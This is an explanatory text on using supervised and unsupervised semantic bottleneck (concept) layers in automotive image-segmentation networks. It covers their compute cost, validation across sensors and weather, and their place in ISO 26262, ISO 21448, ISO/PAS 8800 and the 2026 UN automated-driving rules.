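A car's computer has to process a steady stream of camera images, and the car keeps moving during any delay. At 50 km/h, it travels 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. An engineer who wants to use a concept layer in a car therefore has to know how much computation it adds.

### What the layer costs to compute

Placing a supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB) after PSPNet's pyramid reduces the computation. The concept layer maps 4096 input channels to 70 concepts, with one weight per channel and concept pair and one bias per concept, for a total of 4096 × 70 + 70 = 286,790 parameters. A 3×3 convolution with 512 outputs follows it. This convolution has 4096 × 512 × 9 weights, or about 18.9 million, in the original network, but only 0.32 million with 70 input channels. Together, the concept layer and the smaller convolution have about 3% of the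 original convolution's weights.

The network applies each weight once at every location, so it performs as many multiplications per location as it has weights. The whole of PSPNet, counted the same way with a standard ResNet-101, performs roughly 64 million multiplications per location.

| Position and number of concepts | Affected layers, original | Affected layers, with bottleneck | Saving for the whole network |
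|---|---|---|---|
| after stage 4, 70 concepts | 2.6 million | 0.25 million | about 4% |
| after the pyramid, 70 concepts | 18.9 million | 0.61 million | about 29% |
| after the pyramid, 377 concepts | 18.9 million | 3.3 million | about 24% |

Any linear layer with 70 outputs would give the same saving, whether or not those outputs stood for named concepts. The saving is small after stage 4, where the bottleneck preserved PSPNet's accuracy best.

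The delay won't necessarily fall by the same percentage. The chip still has to compute all 4,096 channels and read them from memory before it can reduce them to 70. PSPNet's grid has an eighth of the image's width and height, so for a full-size Cityscapes image these channels take up 268 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Many chips also process channels in fixed groups, so 70 channels may take as long as 80 or 96. In a car, the slowest running time matters more than the average, and it depends on what else the chip is running. Losch and colleagues report no running times, so an engineer would have to measure the delay on the intended hardware.

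An engineer could also leave the original network intact and run the concept layer alongside it. This would increase the number of multiplications by less than half a per cent, but the output would no longer have to depend on the concepts.

Networks in cars often use 8-bit numbers to save time and power, so each value is rounded to one of 256 levels. Channels in an unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB) output only 0 or 1, so rounding changes their output only where two scores nearly tie. A supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB) passes on raw values, and the layers after it may rely on small differences between them. Engineers would have to measure the SSB network's segmentation accuracy and AUiC again after converting it to 8-bit numbers.

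### New cameras, countries and weather

Checking that the channels still match their names takes more work than measuring the delay. Losch and colleagues trained the concept layer on Broden+ photographs, most of which don't resemble street scenes, and tested it on images of mostly German cities without heavy rain or snow. Those tests give little evidence of whether the channels would match their names in a Norwegian winter or with a different image sensor.

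Changes in sensor, weather and country are each likely to affect different channels. A new sensor may reproduce colours differently, which matters most for materials such as "skin" and "foliage". Snow can hide a crosswalk, and trains and shop fronts look different from country to country.

The concept layer also depends on the exact network before it, because its weights apply to 4,096 specific channels. If the manufacturer retrains the earlier layers for a software update, those channels may carry different information. The concept layer then needs retraining and rechecking, even if the camera and country stay the same.

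Such a check requires many labelled examples. In a set of 100 images like Cityscapes-Parts, a concept may appear in only 11. If its channel responds correctly in all 11, its true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, because a channel that fails that often would pass by luck about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.24)^{11} \approx 0.05$$

Lowering this limit to 1% requires 299 independent examples without a failure. Three types of camera, ten countries and five kinds of weather and light make 150 combinations, so 100 images of each would total 15,000. Labelling them would take 22,500 hours at the hour and a half per image that Cityscapes needed. A manufacturer would probably have to label selectively, for example only the concepts named in a safety requirement.

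Unlabelled images can help engineers decide which conditions to check. If the average "skin" value is much higher on rainy nights, the images may contain more people, or the channel may be responding to headlights on wet asphalt. Someone has to look at the images to find out which.

### Lidar, radar and video

Losch and colleagues tested their bottlenecks on single camera images, and many of their concepts don't suit other sensors. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to each point and the strength of its reflection. At close range, the points may form a clear enough shape to recognise a wheel or a torso, but lidar can't distinguish a red light from a green one, and "skin" would be very difficult to detect. Radar measures distance and speed, usually too coarsely to outline parts of a person, although moving legs produce a typical pattern of speeds. A concept list for these sensors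 would have to be based on what they measure. Reusing labels drawn on photographs would also require aligning them precisely with the lidar or radar data.

*TRIM*, the lidar monitor for missed objects, avoids the problem because it doesn't name concepts. CW-Net takes the perception software's scene description as input, so it could in principle work with any sensors that feed this software, but their errors also affect its output.

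Video can support concepts that a single image can't, such as a pedestrian turning towards the road. It also allows a simple plausibility check. If the value for "leg" is high in one frame, low in the next and high again in the third, the channel is probably wrong, because a leg wouldn't disappear for only a thirtieth of a second. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* used video but didn't record where in the frame each concept is.

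### What the safety standards cover

Three international documents are relevant to such a network:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, including those caused by development mistakes. It grades the required rigour in automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur although nothing is broken, because a function isn't good enough for a situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way.
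- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, data, testing, measures during operation and the argument that the AI system is safe.

The beacon error is a good example of the failures ISO 21448 covers. The network labelled a beacon as a person, though the camera and the chip may have worked perfectly. Under the standard, developers have to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off such failures.

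None of the three prescribes a particular network design, so a manufacturer can comply without a concept layer, but they do require evidence. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, a company needs an accepted safety case to show compliance with ISO 26262, not just verbal statements. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. At higher ASILs, the company also needs an independent assessment. The guideline adds that most contracts with car electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so suppliers have a commercial reason to look for better evidence about neural networks.

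### Concepts as part of a safety case

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed using concepts in a safety case. Both worked at Continental, and Schwalbe later helped develop the fuzzy-logic monitor for body parts. They consider the methods suggested in ISO 26262 insufficient for neural networks. A network can fail because it is too sensitive to small changes in its input, because its training data don't represent real road conditions, or because its internal representation or logic is wrong.

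Robustness checks address small input changes, and systematic testing can reveal poor generalisation. To address wrong internal logic, Schwalbe and Schels want evidence that the network uses the concepts its task requires and combines them sensibly. A network that reads speed limits, for example, must be able to distinguish digits. They found a lack of quantitative methods for this part of the argument and propose a procedure called concept enforcement:

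1. Identify the concepts and relations that matter for the task, for example from the vocabulary of a generator of synthetic images.
2. Define a formal language from them.
3. Write rules in this language, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".
4. Use an automatic solver to check whether the network obeys the rules.
5. If it doesn't, retrain it, for example with counterexamples and a modified loss.

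Such rules could be written in terms of an SSB's channels. However, a proof about channel values does not guarantee correct labels if the channels misidentify concepts. A solver might prove that high values for "leg" and "foot" always lead to the label "person". The network would then follow the rule and still mislabel the beacon as a person, because both values were high there.

Schwalbe and Schels also suggest splitting a network at a layer that people can read, so that engineers can test the parts separately. They argue that the effort needed to argue that a network is safe grows exponentially with its size. A semantic bottleneck is a natural place to split the network. Engineers could compare the concept maps with labels and then test the later layers on many combinations of concept values. Leakage would weaken this approach, because the later layers could depend on differences in channel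 values that no specification covers.

Their experiment covers only the preliminary step of finding a concept in a trained network. The network sorted small pictures of German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy, and the researchers looked for the digits on five speed-limit signs. Their linear detector reads a window of 3 by 4 locations because a smaller one might contain only the lower half of a digit, where 3 and 5 look the same.

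For the digit 3, the best mean overlap with the labelled area was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Reaching this score required first training the detector on a balanced set of image sections with and without the digit. Without that step, the same loss function reached 0.09, and the best alternative reached 0.33. These are modest results for signs so uniform that the researchers could label the digit positions by a fixed rule. They didn't enforce a concept, split the network or verify a rule. They base their view that enforcement needn't reduce accuracy on results from other work.

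### Requirements, test coverage and monitors

Under ISO 26262, engineers derive requirements and then test against them. A named channel lets them write a requirement for the middle of a network. For example, at least one of "head", "torso" and "leg" might have to exceed a set value for 99% of pedestrians within 30 metres in daylight. A pedestrian for whom none of the three exceeded that value would count as a failure at or before the bottleneck, whatever label the later layers produced. The set value would need calibration, because concept training doesn't fix the baseline the channels share. To support the 99% requirement with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about 300 pedestrians per condition without a miss.

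Error clusters could help with ISO 21448 by suggesting triggering conditions. The beacon cluster suggests that upright, skin-coloured objects at the roadside may be one. An engineer could photograph or simulate many such objects in different shapes and colours and count how often the network classifies them as people. Varying the colour would also test whether it caused the error.

Concepts can also describe what a test set covers, which would be useful for the data and testing requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. An engineer could list the combinations of part and material that never occur in the test images. "Torso" with "plastic" might be missing if nobody in the images wears a raincoat. The list has to come from human labels, because if it came from the network's own channels, the beacon would count as an example of skin and the person in the doorway would hardly count.

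A monitor that checks concepts while the car is driving is a safety mechanism, so it must meet its own safety requirements. ISO 26262 also calls for an analysis of failures that can affect several elements at once. A monitor that reads the bottleneck shares all the earlier layers with the segmentation network, so a manufacturer couldn't present it as independent protection against a missed pedestrian.

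### KI Absicherung

Germany's federal economics ministry funded the research project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), which worked on safety evidence for neural networks in automated driving, with pedestrian detection as its main example. The work it supported includes *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020), which presents a method for reading concepts from a trained network without retraining it.

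Their method also shows which information a layer has discarded. An autoencoder first turns the image into an encoding $\bar z$, from which it can reconstruct the image. Two further networks, both invertible, then process this encoding:

$$v = t(\bar z \mid z), \qquad (e_0, e_1, \dots, e_K) = e(\bar z)$$

Here $z$ is the output of the layer under study, and $v$ is the information about the image that this layer has discarded. The factors $e_1$ to $e_K$ stand for named concepts, such as glasses or hair colour, which the method learns from pairs of images that share the concept. The factor $e_0$ holds everything the named concepts don't cover. An SSB has no factor like $e_0$, which is one reason it can leak.

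Because $e$ is invertible, the researchers can change one factor, turn the result back into an image and measure how much the network's output changes. When they did this with a face-recognition network, its output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. The network may therefore fail to recognise people after they put on glasses.

The same procedure could test one of the rules Schwalbe and Schels suggest, that pedestrian detection should not depend on clothing colour. An engineer would change only this colour and compare the detections. But Rombach and colleagues tested their method on faces, animals and digits, not road scenes. Their face and animal images measured 128 by 128 pixels, and a full street with several distant pedestrians would be much harder to encode and reconstruct.

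### UN and EU rules

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving. The rules have two versions because two treaties apply. The version under the 1998 treaty became a global technical regulation on 24 June, with votes from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

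The version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. However, a United Nations treaty notice (2026) allows six months for objections, and the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

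Under the new rules, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after sale, and show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the required safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Concept tests could be part of that evidence, but they are optional. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, whose experts helped develop the rules, describes them as strictly technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

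One of the requirements is that manufacturers show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Concepts could be especially useful for this. If the "leg" channel responds to real pedestrians but not to simulated ones, the network's behaviour in a simulated test may not carry over to the road. *C-DFF* already makes such comparisons between real and simulated data, though with whole object classes.

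The rules may also affect which concepts to include. In May 2026, experts who reviewed the draft noted that it lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The 70 street concepts include no animal parts, so they would provide little evidence of how a network recognises a deer at the roadside.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft of more detailed guidance, including on the evidence manufacturers should supply. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on AI is due to submit a reference document in June 2027.

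The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system against technical specifications, and a 2026 amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking.

### Concepts in an incident log

The UN rules also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data and manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. Recorded concept values could show an investigator whether the network detected a pedestrian's legs just before a collision.

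Storing concept maps takes a lot of space. At 16 bits per number, the 70 maps for one full-size image take up 4.6 megabytes, compared with 6.3 megabytes for the uncompressed image. Half a minute at ten images per second would take up 1.4 gigabytes. Storing compressed images with the exact version of the software would usually make more sense, because investigators could then recompute the concepts and any other layer they wanted to see. Compression changes the image slightly, so they would have to check that the network still makes the same mistake.

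A single unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB) needs only one byte per location to record the active channel, or about 33 kilobytes per image. A log of half a minute would fit into 10 megabytes. But the channels mostly correspond to whole classes, so the log would add little information beyond the final labels.

### Research funding and production cars

Suppliers have supported and carried out much of the research. A Bosch laboratory helped fund the work of Losch and colleagues, and researchers at Continental, Aisin and AUMOVIO have published their own studies. This shows that the companies are interested in the idea, but it isn't evidence that they use it in their products. Motional tested CW-Net, an experimental planner, in a real car with a safety driver at the wheel.

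None of these publications documents a concept layer in a production vehicle, but manufacturers rarely publish the designs of the networks they sell, so some vehicles may use one.
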